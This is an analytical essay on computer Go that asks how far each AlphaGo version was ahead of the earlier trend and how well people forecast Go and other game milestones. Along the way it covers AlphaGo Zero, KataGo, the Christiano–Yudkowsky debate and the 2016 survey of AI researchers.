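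In January 2017 a version called AlphaGo Master played top professionals online and won all 60 games, though with short time limits. That May it beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player, by three games to none.

### Learning without human games

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned entirely by playing itself, without any human games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) lists other simplifications. The program's input was just the stones on the board, without features designed by people. A single network both suggested moves and estimated the winner, and the program no longer used rollouts.

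The most important change was to train the network on the results of its own search. For each move in a training game, the program ran 1,600 simulations. This search usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, so DeepMind trained the network to match the search's move probabilities and to predict who would win. The improved network made later searches stronger, which in turn produced better training data. DeepMind tested each new version of the network in 400 games against the current best, and the new version replaced it in self-play only if it won more than 55% of them.

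After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours it beat that version 100–0, running on 4 TPUs while the older version used 48. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, and it beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

The result against Master shows that a program could reach the top without human examples. We can't tell from it how much those examples had limited Master, because Master also used rollouts and hand-designed features. For a cleaner comparison, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network on human games. That network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player overtook it in playing strength within a day. Better network design also helped. In separate tests, using a newer type of layer and merging the two networks each added about 600 Elo points.

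Grace (2020) dates superhuman play to 2017 in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, based on the win over Ke Jie and the 89–11 result. Grace estimates that programs had passed beginner level by 1987, so they took more than 30 years to cross the human range. The starting date is uncertain. If Zobrist's program counts as a beginner, the crossing took 49 years, the same as AI Impacts' longer estimate for chess.

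### Go programs since AlphaGo

Other developers' programs soon caught up with the professionals too. In March 2017 a new version of Zen and the Chinese program Fine Art each beat Ryo Ichiriki, a Japanese 7-dan professional, without a handicap. In August 2016 Zen, running without a GPU or a value network, had lost to Chun-hsun Chou even with a two-stone handicap. Eleven months later it beat Chou in two even games.

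DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition after the Ke Jie match and extended its method to chess and shogi in a program called AlphaZero. At first, repeating the work in Go took a lot of computing power. Facebook trained ELF OpenGo on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, while the Leela Zero project relied on volunteers' computers for years.

KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, sharply reduced the computation needed for training. Wu (2019) reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that it passed ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, using about a fiftieth of the computation. One of Wu's changes was to run a full search on only a quarter of the moves in most of the training and a quick search on the rest, so that KataGo could play more games with the same computation. Another was to train the network to predict who would own each point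 at the end of the game, because the final territory shows which part of the board the network misjudged, while a win or loss alone doesn't. Some of these techniques are specific to Go, so the reduction may not carry over fully to other problems.

Volunteers now supply the computing power for KataGo's training. By 2022 its training had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single GPU, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, but specially trained opponents could still beat KataGo. In July 2026 KataGo's developers released the first version that supports transformers, the type of network used in large language models. They described the new models as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, and in late August they were about to start using them to generate training games.

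## How far ahead of the trend was AlphaGo?

AlphaGo was ahead of the earlier trend by almost any measure, but how far ahead depends on the version and on whether progress is measured in Elo points or handicap stones. In Elo points, the version that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 was about five to nine years early, and AlphaGo Zero, the strongest version, was roughly ten to fifteen years early by October 2017. In handicap stones, the version that beat Lee was only two or three years early.

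### Christiano's estimate

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the risks of advanced AI, argued about the size of the jump in a September 2021 conversation, whose transcript they published with Cotra. Yudkowsky expects AI to improve in sudden leaps and Christiano expects more gradual progress, so AlphaGo was an awkward example for Christiano.

Christiano first measured progress in stones. Go programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980 and had reached amateur 4 or 5 dan in 2012. By his reading of DeepMind's ratings, the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was four or five stones stronger, with one of those stones due to greater computing power during play. That put it almost exactly on the trend. But he thought this understated the jump, because the program was a prototype and still improving quickly. The final system was about eight stones stronger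 than that version. After allowing three stones for computing power, he put it five or six years ahead of the trend.

Two and a half hours later he redid the sum in Elo. He took the earlier rate of progress as 200 points a year and put the final system about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012:

years of progress = 3,200 ÷ 200 = 16

years early = 16 − 5 = 11

Christiano subtracted at least two years for hardware and a little more because DeepMind's ratings probably exaggerated the gaps between its strongest programs. That left seven to nine years. In a later edit, he gave ten years as his best guess, all things considered, but didn't explain why he had moved the estimate back up. AI Impacts starts to count an advance as a discontinuity at ten years.

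### Which AlphaGo, and which year?

Christiano called the final system AlphaZero, but his figure fits AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that Silver and colleagues rated at 5,185. A list in the Go forum discussion *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science* puts AlphaZero at about 4,500. With that rating, the same calculation gives 13 years of progress and a lead of eight years.

The starting date of the comparison is also a problem. The strongest earlier program on DeepMind's scale was Crazy Stone, at 1,929 points, and Silver and colleagues list it as the 2015 version. If the comparison starts in 2015, AlphaGo Zero came only two years later, which makes it 14 years early instead of 11.

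Crazy Stone's rating belongs to the later date, but 2012 may still be the fairer starting point. Programs improved slowly between 2012 and 2015 and fell below the old trend, and AI Impacts doesn't count progress that only catches up to the trend as part of a discontinuity. Zen's rank on the KGS server rose from 5 dan in 2012 to 6 dan in DeepMind's list, so a true 2012 rating would have been perhaps 150 to 230 points lower than 1,929. That would raise Christiano's 11 years to about 12.

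All of these figures are for AlphaGo as a single advance, but DeepMind produced four main versions in two years. The next table compares each version with the one before it, and the first with Crazy Stone, using Christiano's rate of 200 points a year.

| Version | Date | Elo rating | Gain | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | October 2015 | 3,144 | 1,215 | 5 to 6 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | March 2016 | 3,739 | 595 | 3 |
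| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 | 5 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 327 | 1 |

None of the four steps equals ten years of progress at the old rate. If DeepMind had published only its last version, the record would contain one discontinuity of 14 years. Because it also published the intermediate versions, the record contains a moderate jump followed by two years in which AlphaGo gained about 1,000 points a year, five times the old rate.

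### How fast were Go programs improving before?

Christiano's trend of one stone a year comes from Grace, whose report appeared in December 2013, too early for AlphaGo to have influenced it. The trend is based on several rough sources. In the Ing Foundation's prize matches, programs gained a little under a stone a year, but unevenly. The record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and didn't fall at all over another three years. Zen gained nearly one dan a year on KGS. Estimates by Go programmers and players cover the earlier decades, when few programs had proper ratings.

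Christiano converted stones into Elo using DeepMind's statement that one amateur dan on KGS is worth about 230 points. DeepMind's test games suggest that this is too high. GNU Go, ranked 5 kyu, had a rating of 431, and Crazy Stone, ranked 6 dan, had a rating of 1,929. They were ten ranks and about 1,500 points apart, or 150 points per rank. Silver and colleagues also had AlphaGo give other programs four handicap stones, which raised those programs' ratings by 458 to 597 points. Four stones gave three free moves under the rules they used, so each free move was worth 150 to 200 points.

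If one stone a year was equivalent to 150 Elo a year, the 3,200-point gap represents 21 years of progress, and AlphaGo Zero was 16 years ahead of the trend.

Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs from the 1970s onwards gained an average of 84 Elo points a year. They worked out each program's rank from its opponents and handicaps, then converted the rank to the European Go Federation's scale, where amateur ranks are 100 points apart. A gain of 84 points is a little under one rank a year, almost the same pace that Grace found. On DeepMind's scale, where a rank is 230 points, that is 193 points a year, which makes AlphaGo Zero about 12 years early. Dividing the 3,200 points by 84 would instead give 38 years of progress and make AlphaGo Zero 33 years early, but that calculation mixes the two scales.

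Even the converted figure is rough. The 84-point average includes AlphaGo itself, which makes the earlier trend look steeper than it was. Thompson and colleagues' data may also mix the two scales, since they quote a rating of 5,135 for AlphaGo Zero, which is close to DeepMind's figure and far above anything on the European scale.

Their study also shows how much Go programs' ratings normally vary around the trend. Across 104 observations since 1990, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 246 Elo points, close to the 242 they found in chess. But compute accounted for only 49% of the variation in Go ratings, against 88% in chess. When they compared each observation with the one before it, to check that the link wasn't just two quantities rising over the same period, the gain fell to 209 points and the share of variation explained by compute fell to 24%.

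A Go program's rating typically differed from the fitted line by about 395 points, more than twice the 180 in chess. Measured in years of compute growth, the typical gap was almost the same in both games, at 5.5 years in Go and 5.3 in chess, because Go programmers increased their compute much faster. Compute grew by 95% a year in Go and 38% in chess. At the fitted rates, a year of typical growth added about 71 points in Go and 34 in chess.

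AlphaGo Fan's lead of five or six years is therefore within the usual scatter, while AlphaGo Zero's is well outside it. This comparison slightly understates how unusual AlphaGo Fan's lead was, because the scatter comes from weak programs as well as strong ones. A chart of only the best program each year would probably be smoother, so a five-year jump would stand out more.

### Stones or Elo?

Before Christiano switched to Elo, Yudkowsky had objected to his use of stones. Yudkowsky thought Elo was the obvious measure and worried that somebody had searched in hindsight for a unit that made AlphaGo look predictable. He asked what the history of computer chess would look like if people measured it in pawn handicaps. He considered going from amateur 5 dan to the top of the professional game in four years an enormous leap, and he doubted whether the earlier programs had really been 5 dan.

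In the transcript from Christiano and colleagues, Christiano replied that by "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, the amount one stone is worth among amateurs. He also pointed out that the chart of Go progress was older than AlphaGo. Yudkowsky accepted the first answer, and the second refutes the charge of hindsight. But Christiano did the calculation in Elo only after this exchange, and he then roughly doubled his estimate, so the choice of unit mattered.

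If a stone means an actual handicap, the best programs of March 2015 were probably three or four stones weaker than the top professionals, judging by their handicap games. A year later, AlphaGo beat Lee with no handicap. At one stone a year, closing that gap would have taken three or four years, so the win came two or three years early. In Elo, AlphaGo Lee was 1,810 points above Crazy Stone, or about nine years of progress at 200 points a year.

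Stones and Elo can give different pictures of the same improvement because a stone is worth more Elo among stronger players. DeepMind said that AlphaGo Master was three stones stronger than the version that beat Lee, and its rating was 1,119 points higher, or about 370 per stone. Even that conversion may not carry over to games against people. On the Go forum, a player quoted by seberle compared converting such Elo gaps into handicaps to "converting apples to volts". The example was Leela Zero, a program that easily beat the professional Haylee in an even game and again when it gave her two stones. When it gave her three, it played absurd moves and lost easily. The same player would have expected a human that dominant to win even after giving her three stones.

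The number of handicap stones a program can gain is also limited. seberle recalled reading, before AlphaGo, that some professionals thought the best humans would need no more than four stones against perfect play. If that is right, a program that began four stones below the champion could gain at most eight stones. At the old rate that is eight years of progress, so a ten-year discontinuity would be impossible. Yudkowsky had a different intuition and would not have been shocked if even a perfect player couldn't beat Lee after giving him nine stones.

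Which unit to use depends on the question. Elo better measures how likely a program is to win, which is what most people wanted to know in 2016. Stones come closer to measuring how many points a player loses through mistakes, and by that measure the best programs of 2015 were already near the top.

### How much of the lead came from hardware?

The day before the Lee match, Brundage argued that AlphaGo's hardware made its lead over earlier programs look larger than it was. On the smallest machine DeepMind used in testing, with one GPU and 48 CPUs, AlphaGo was rated 2,181, which Brundage considered only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen. On the largest, with 280 GPUs and 1,920 CPUs, it was rated 3,168. More hardware could therefore raise the same program from amateur to professional strength. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was probably stronger than earlier programs on equal hardware, but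 by much less than the headline ratings suggested.

The one-GPU version is a poor basis for that comparison. Its 250-point lead over Crazy Stone corresponds to an expected score of about 81%, which is more than a slight advantage. More importantly, adding a second GPU raised AlphaGo's rating by 557 points, while increasing from two GPUs to eight added only 152. All of these versions ran 40 search threads at once, so a single GPU probably couldn't process their requests fast enough. With two GPUs, AlphaGo was already about 800 points above Crazy Stone, equal to four years of progress at the old rate.

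The low end of DeepMind's tests also includes a version that rated 2,203 with eight GPUs but only one search thread, so it used little of its hardware.

For the match with Fan Hui, DeepMind used 176 GPUs instead of eight, and about 25 times as many CPUs. The extra hardware added 250 points, which agrees with the one stone that Christiano had allowed for it. Without those points, AlphaGo Fan was four or five years ahead of the trend instead of five or six. Subtracting all 250 points may be too much, because the old trend already included better hardware, and only hardware beyond that normal growth should count against AlphaGo. Grace thought hardware was responsible for about half of all progress in Go, and Thompson and colleagues' figures show that the compute used by Go programs nearly doubled every year.

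Go programs had run on very large machines before AlphaGo. Thompson and colleagues found two peaks in the cost of Go hardware, one in 2008, when MoGo's developers borrowed supercomputers, and the other at AlphaGo's match with Lee. MoGo still needed a nine-stone handicap to beat a professional, so spending without neural networks was not enough to beat professionals in even games.

AlphaGo Zero is harder to adjust, because its developers moved most of the computing from play into training. Google DeepMind (2017) put the rated power of AlphaGo Fan's hardware at more than 40,000 watts and AlphaGo Lee's at around 10,000. AlphaGo Zero played on four TPUs and needed far less power than either. Even without search, choosing each move from a single evaluation of the board, its network scored 3,055, about 1,100 points above Crazy Stone. The network had first trained for 40 days on 29 million games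 against itself.

Christiano's two-year deduction covers only the hardware used during play. Nobody has a good figure for training, because earlier Go programs trained so little that there is no trend to compare with.

Brundage also wanted to adjust for data and effort. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on 160,000 games from KGS and had a far larger team than earlier developers. Adjusting for these helps us judge how good DeepMind's ideas were, but it doesn't shrink the jump in playing strength. A forecaster in 2014 who expected Go programs to gain one stone a year would have been just as wrong if a bigger budget had caused the jump.

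### How reliable are the top ratings?

*Truth From Zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 Elo points above the best humans. Under the Elo formula, a player 1,500 points behind should win about one game in 5,600. No human has played AlphaGo Zero in a published match, so the rating gap comes from a chain of results between programs.

Such chains tend to exaggerate differences in strength, because a program that has trained against its predecessor can learn to exploit that predecessor's particular weaknesses and beat it more often than its results against other players would predict. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". Those were the only human results they used, so the part of the scale above AlphaGo Lee's 3,739 points depends on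 games between DeepMind's own programs. That part accounts for nearly half of the gap between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaGo Master's 60 straight wins against professionals give a rough check on its rating. A player with a 95% chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row about one time in twenty, and a 95% chance corresponds to a lead of about 500 points. The streak is therefore good evidence of a 500-point lead, but we can't tell from it whether the lead was 500 or 1,200. The best humans were rated about 3,600, so the streak supports a rating of 4,100 at most, compared with Master's official 4,858. Counting from 2012, a rating of 4,100 would put Master about six years ahead of the trend instead of ten.

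Elo also assumes that one number per player is enough to predict who beats whom. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes programs trained to beat KataGo, which won more than 97% of their games against it when it was playing at superhuman strength. They won by steering it into positions where it made huge blunders, yet amateurs could beat these programs. No set of Elo ratings can fit these results, because KataGo would have to be rated far above the amateurs and far below a program that loses to them.

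A very high rating therefore measures how well a program does against opponents who play normally, and a program with such a rating can still have serious weaknesses. It isn't obvious that this means ratings overstate AlphaGo's lead over the old trend, because older programs such as Handtalk had the same problem.

In Elo terms, ten years seems a reasonable central estimate of how far AlphaGo Zero was ahead of the trend. Converting the old trend at 150 points per stone would raise the estimate, while accounting for inflated ratings and extra hardware would lower it. The table shows how much each choice changes the result. In the table, "Crazy Stone" refers to the program's rating of 1,929, dated either to 2015, when DeepMind tested it, or to 2012, as in Christiano's calculation.

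| End point | Starting point | Earlier trend per year | Hardware deducted | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, 2015 | Crazy Stone, 2012 | 1 stone (230 Elo) | 1 stone | About 1 |
| AlphaGo Fan, 2015 | Crazy Stone, 2015 | 200 Elo | 250 Elo | 4 to 5 |
| AlphaGo Fan, 2015 | Crazy Stone, 2015 | 200 Elo | None | 5 to 6 |
| AlphaGo Lee, 2016 | 3 or 4 handicap stones below the top, 2015 | 1 stone | None | 2 to 3 |
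| AlphaGo Lee, 2016 | Crazy Stone, 2012 | 200 Elo | None | 5 |
| AlphaGo Lee, 2016 | Crazy Stone, 2015 | 200 Elo | None | 8 to 9 |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | Crazy Stone, 2012 | 200 Elo | None | 8 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Crazy Stone, 2012 | 200 Elo | 2 years | 9 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Crazy Stone, 2012 | 200 Elo | None | 11 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Crazy Stone, 2012 | 84 points, converted to 193 Elo | None | 12 |
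| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Crazy Stone, 2015 | 200 Elo | None | 14 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Crazy Stone, 2012 | 150 Elo | None | 16 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Crazy Stone, 2012 | 84 points, not converted (mixes two scales) | None | 33 |

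## Who predicted the Go result, and how did forecasts for other games fare?

AlphaGo was some years ahead of the old trend, but people's expectations varied far more than the estimates of that lead. Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble* quotes Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, telling reporters in January 2016 that the win over Fan Hui was "five to 10 years ahead of what people were expecting". Yet one programmer had predicted in 2011 that programs would overtake the best humans by 2015. Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to collect expert opinion on Go, so the record consists mostly of remarks that people happened to record.

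### Forecasts from 1997 to 2015

The most famous forecast, and one of the worst, came from the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut. In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, he said that it might take a computer a hundred years or longer to beat humans at Go. He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent person could learn to beat every existing program in a few months. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), which quoted him, calculated that a Go machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead, and still couldn't judge the positions it reached. Both points were fair descriptions of Go programs in 1997, but the weakness of one method is poor evidence of how long people will take to find a better one.

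Hut wasn't a computer scientist, but some specialists were pessimistic too. Jonathan Schaeffer of the University of Alberta, who had written game-playing programs for decades, thought in about 2004 that he wouldn't live to see a program beat the top professionals. By 2014 he found it plausible that one would do so soon, he told IEEE Spectrum in *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*

Monte Carlo tree search had meanwhile changed the outlook. According to Brundage, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the recent trend in playing strength in 2011 and predicted that programs would become superhuman in four years. Handicap games against professionals give almost the same date. Programs needed nine stones in 2008 and five in August 2011, so at that rate they would have needed none by the middle of 2015.

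In a 2011 forum thread, *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, a Go player called palapiku was struck that Zen had been only 1 dan about two years earlier, and guessed that better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" away.

The following March, Zen reached 6 dan in fast games. In *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, yoyoma (2012) asked forum members how long a program would take to hold a steady 7 dan. Of the 27 who voted, 22 expected it within two years. Zen first reached 7 dan nearly four years later, in January 2016, and nobody had chosen the poll's option of three to five years.

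By 2014 progress had slowed. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, told Wired that a win over a champion was about ten years away. Early in 2015 Brundage asked Michael Bowling, who had led the development of a program that essentially solved a two-player form of poker. Bowling said it would take five years at most.

Also around the start of 2015, Regan tried a calculation in *The New Chess World Champion*. He measured a game's "depth" as the number of steps of about 200 Elo points between a typical adult beginner and the world champion. By this measure, chess has 11 steps, shogi (Japanese chess) has 14 and Go has 25. Chess programs were almost 14 steps above a beginner and were taking about nine years to gain each further step. If Go programs were at the same point and improved at the same rate, they would take 99 years to gain the 11 steps left to the world champion's level.

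Regan warned Go players not to count on that, because better algorithms had sometimes made chess programs improve abruptly. The method did much better on shogi. Humans were barely holding off shogi programs at the time, as the measure suggested. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) reports that in 2017 Ponanza became the first program to beat the holder of the Meijin title, one of the two most prestigious in shogi.

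The table compares these forecasts with the outcome, which is the win over Lee Sedol in March 2016 for all but the 2012 poll.

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Piet Hut | 2097 or later | Judgement | At least 81 years too late |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita | 2015 | Trend in Go programs | 1 year too early |
| 2011 | palapiku | About 2021 | Judgement | 5 years too late |
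| 2012 | 22 of 27 Go players | 7 dan on KGS by 2014 | Mostly unstated | About 2 years too early, or more |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom | About 2024 | Judgement | 8 years too late |
| 2015 | Michael Bowling | By 2020 | Judgement | Correct |
| 2015 | Regan | 2114, with a warning | Trend in chess programs | 98 years too late |

### Did extrapolation beat intuition?

Brundage argued that the few people who had actually extrapolated progress in Go "weren't that far off". Research on forecasting had already found that simple models usually beat experts' intuition. His main evidence is Yamashita's forecast, which is less impressive than it looks.

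Progress fell behind Yamashita's trend soon after he extended it. In March 2014, programs still needed a four-stone handicap against professionals, as they had two years earlier. A forecast made then from all the results since 2008 would have assumed a gain of a little under one stone a year and put an even match in late 2018. The two most recent years alone showed no progress, so extending them would have given no date. AlphaGo then moved programs ahead of Yamashita's trend. His forecast was nearly right because the slowdown and the jump, neither of which he had predicted, roughly cancelled out.

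The Go players in the 2012 poll were not so lucky. One of them extrapolated from Zen's steady rise that a program would reach 7 dan in slower games by September 2012. This was a sensible short-term forecast, but it was wrong because of the slowdown.

The two methods also overlap, and the choice of trend mattered at least as much as the decision to extrapolate. Coulom's forecast of ten years would have required programs to gain 0.4 stones a year, which is less than half the long-run rate but faster than any progress in the previous two years. He knew those results as well as anyone and may well have had them in mind. Regan's forecast of 99 years came from an explicit extrapolation, and it missed by more than Hut's guess did.

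People may also have remembered the successful forecasts better than the failed ones. Brundage wrote after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, when people had reason to recall who had been optimistic. He reported Bowling's answer a year after their conversation. Brundage complained, fairly, that the claims of a ten-year surprise rested on "cherry-picked and unscientific expert polls", but the successful forecasts are no better as a sample. We don't know how many programmers predicted superhuman Go for 2010 and didn't mention it afterwards.

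So the evidence for extrapolation is one good forecast that was partly lucky. The conclusion that informed people disagreed is better supported. Coulom estimated ten years in 2014, and a few months later Bowling estimated five at most.

### Could anyone have predicted DeepMind's investment?

None of the dated forecasts was explicitly conditional on the money and effort spent on Go. Brundage thought that forecasters could always have allowed for some improvement beyond the trend if a large company took up the problem. Alex Champandard, who works on AI for games, said that specialists at a gathering about a year before the match generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. IBM had already sped up progress in chess this way.

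Even someone who knew that a company could do it had little evidence until late 2014 that one would. That December, researchers mostly at Google published a network that played Go well without any search. The Chessprogramming wiki lists an MIT Technology Review article from the same month with the headline "Why Neural Networks Look Set to Thrash the Best Human Go Players". Facebook's work on DarkForest became public in 2015. By then an outsider could have put a high probability on a serious corporate attempt within a few years, and many people who were surprised in January 2016 had probably not read the papers.

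The scale of the attempt was harder to foresee because outsiders could not know how many people and processors DeepMind was using. The most useful forecast in early 2015 would have been perhaps two or three years if a large company made a serious attempt, and 2018 or later if progress depended on the usual small teams.

### Predictions just before the match

People could make much better-informed forecasts after DeepMind announced its win over Fan. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), a question on a public forecasting site, attracted 571 forecasters. The day before the first game, they gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, almost unchanged since early February. Metaculus, a similar site, was at 64%. Good Judgment Open's final figure of 98% does not show foresight, because the question stayed open until the match was nearly decided.

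Individual forecasts varied much more. Lee expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. One forecaster on Good Judgment Open gave a 65 to 75% chance that Lee would win every game, and doubted that AlphaGo would reach his level soon. In the forum thread *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, the Go player CutFirstThinkLater thought the most likely score was 4–1 to Lee, closely followed by 5–0 to AlphaGo.

Outsiders had seen how AlphaGo played in October but didn't know how much it had improved since. On DeepMind's scale, the October version was about 350 points below Lee, a gap that implies Lee would win nearly nine games in ten. If the program had improved a lot, it might win nearly every game. A close match was likely only if it had improved by about 350 points.

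Brundage tried to estimate the improvement from DeepMind's tests with different numbers of GPUs. The tests allowed two seconds per move, and he extended the trend to the equivalent of about five minutes, or 150 times as much computation. AlphaGo's projected rating was about 3,500 Elo, roughly the same as Lee's. DeepMind was also improving the program, and Hassabis seemed confident, so Brundage concluded that AlphaGo had "a very good chance" of winning.

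Brundage was right, and he had made his prediction publicly the day before. But the win doesn't confirm the line on his graph. The version of AlphaGo that played in Seoul had larger networks and better training, so we can't tell whether extra thinking time alone would have been enough. Brundage called his model naive and assumed that the returns to hardware would stay about the same.

After Lee lost the first two games, opinion swung toward AlphaGo. In Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?*, 73 forecasters put the chance at 25%. Lee won the fourth game, but events with a 25% chance are common, so this is only weak evidence against their forecast. By May 2017, Go players had little doubt that AlphaGo would win. In a poll that pookpooi posted in *Predict AlphaGo on Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China*, 46 of 53 expected AlphaGo to beat both Ke Jie and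 a team of Chinese professionals, and it did.

### What AI researchers expected in other games

The closest thing to a rigorous poll came just too late to predict the Go result. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers in May and June 2016 who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. They received 352 responses, from 21% of those contacted. Among other things, they asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, eight of which involved games. At least 24 people answered each question.

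According to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the researchers had to say when each task would be feasible, meaning that "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year". They were to ignore whether any lab would want to. This removed the need to predict investment, which had made Go so difficult to forecast, but the answers are hard to check if no lab tries the task.

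Grace and colleagues asked the question in two ways. Some people gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two versions are logically equivalent, but answers to the second tended to imply later dates. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves from both versions.

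The next table gives the year in which this combined forecast reached 50%, and the median year given by people who were asked for one directly. The verdicts come from Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), a blog post that checked all 32 milestones in February 2023.

| Milestone | Combined forecast | Asked for a year | Verdict, February 2023 |
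|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans on new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | 2020 | Not met |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | Met |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | 2022 | 2021 | Not met |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | 2023 | 2021 | Not met |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2026 | Not met |
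| Explain a program's moves clearly to a layman | 2026 | 2026 | Met |
| Play a random computer game like a novice after 10 minutes | 2028 | 2026 | Not met |
| Beat the best Go players with a human amount of practice | 2034 | 2024 | Not met |

The Go row shows how much these medians can depend on the way the question is asked. The combined forecast was 17.6 years, but people who were asked directly for a year gave a median of 8.5 years. A reader could report either figure as what AI researchers believed in 2016.

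Across all 32 milestones, the forecasts held up fairly well. The Rethink Priorities post estimated that the researchers had expected about nine to be met by then, and counted ten as met. It also gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The researchers would have scored 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything to happen 1.5 times as fast.

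Games came more slowly than the researchers expected, while writing and coding came faster. The post rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability for which the researchers had given a date. On that basis, they gave poker a 90% chance by early 2023, three other playing milestones 50% each and the last three 10% each. These seven forecasts, which exclude the milestone about explaining moves, imply that about 2.7 milestones would be met, but only poker was. With so few milestones, the gap could easily be bad luck. Still, researchers who answered two months after AlphaGo's victory were, if anything, too optimistic about the next few games, whereas Go had come sooner than expected.

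Grace and colleagues didn't ask about Dota 2, Diplomacy or Stratego, three games in which programs reached expert level between 2019 and 2022. Including them might have made progress in games look faster.

### When the wording decides

Several of these verdicts depend on how one reads the question. A program beat elite poker professionals in 2019, just when the researchers had expected it, but this may not count as a successful forecast. Katja Grace pointed out in *Atari early* (2020) that the World Series of Poker includes several kinds of poker, and that a program that had mastered one might not win the others.

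Whether AI met the StarCraft forecasts on time depended on how strictly they defined success. In January 2017 Brundage gave a 50% chance that a program would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018, and DeepMind's AlphaStar did so with days to spare. The survey question was much stricter. It required a program to win at least half its games against the best players in the world, "given a video of the screen", while AlphaStar received its information directly from the game's software. Grace thought in 2020 that AI was close to the milestone but had not exactly met it, and in 2023 the Rethink Priorities post still marked it as not met.

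The researchers' Atari forecast can look too cautious or too hopeful, depending on how the milestone's wording is read. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard test set. Grace took this as a sign that a well-resourced lab could probably build, within a year, a program that beats professional testers at every Atari 2600 game. If so, the milestone was feasible about five years before the combined forecast, and the median respondent had given less than a 10% chance of that happening so early. But the console has hundreds of games, nobody had demonstrated such a program, and in 2023 the Rethink Priorities post counted the milestone as not met.

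Researchers gave Angry Birds one of the earliest dates in the survey. The task was to beat the best humans on new levels. An annual contest had this same goal, and its website cited the survey as a reason to do better. We can't tell from the missed deadline whether the forecast was wrong, because "feasible" only required that a large lab could do the task within a year. A large lab might have managed that, but Angry Birds never attracted anything like the resources that DeepMind put into Go.

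AlphaGo had already beaten Lee, so AI Impacts limited the program in its Go milestone to as many games as the best players have played. The question contrasted Lee's estimated 50,000 games with the perhaps hundred million that AlphaGo had played against itself. It didn't mention the continuations that a program examines while choosing each move. A program could play only 50,000 games and still learn from billions of positions that it examined but never played, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as a human amount of practice.

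Forecasting a score avoids most of these arguments about whether a prediction came true. In May 2016 Brundage drew lines through earlier scores on the standard Atari games and predicted that by the end of the year the best program's median score would be around 190 to 250% of a human tester's. DeepMind had two new results that autumn, one near the bottom of that range and one near the top, though he was forecasting only a few months ahead.

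## Why can steady improvement look like a sudden leap?

A milestone such as a win over a champion can seem sudden even when a program has gained strength steadily because, unlike with Atari scores, forecasters have no earlier values to extrapolate from. Steady progress can also look sudden because the best humans are close together in skill, because a company can spend a great deal at once, or because a new method can improve unnoticed until it passes the old one. All four helped make AlphaGo's success look sudden. Experiments with small games and language models suggest that performance often rises smoothly as developers add compute to a single method, but some abilities do appear abruptly, however researchers score them.

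### Winning a match is a threshold

Suppose a program is 200 Elo points weaker than the champion. Its chance of winning a single game is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(200/400)) = 0.24

To win a five-game match, it must win at least three games. If there are no draws and each game is independent of the others, the chance of that is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.080 + 0.013 + 0.001 = 0.09

The three terms are the chances of winning exactly three, four and five games, and the 10 and the 5 are the numbers of different orders in which three and four wins can come. A program 200 points stronger than the champion has the reverse odds, with about a 91% chance of winning the match. The table shows a program that gains 200 points every year, roughly the rate at which Go programs used to improve.

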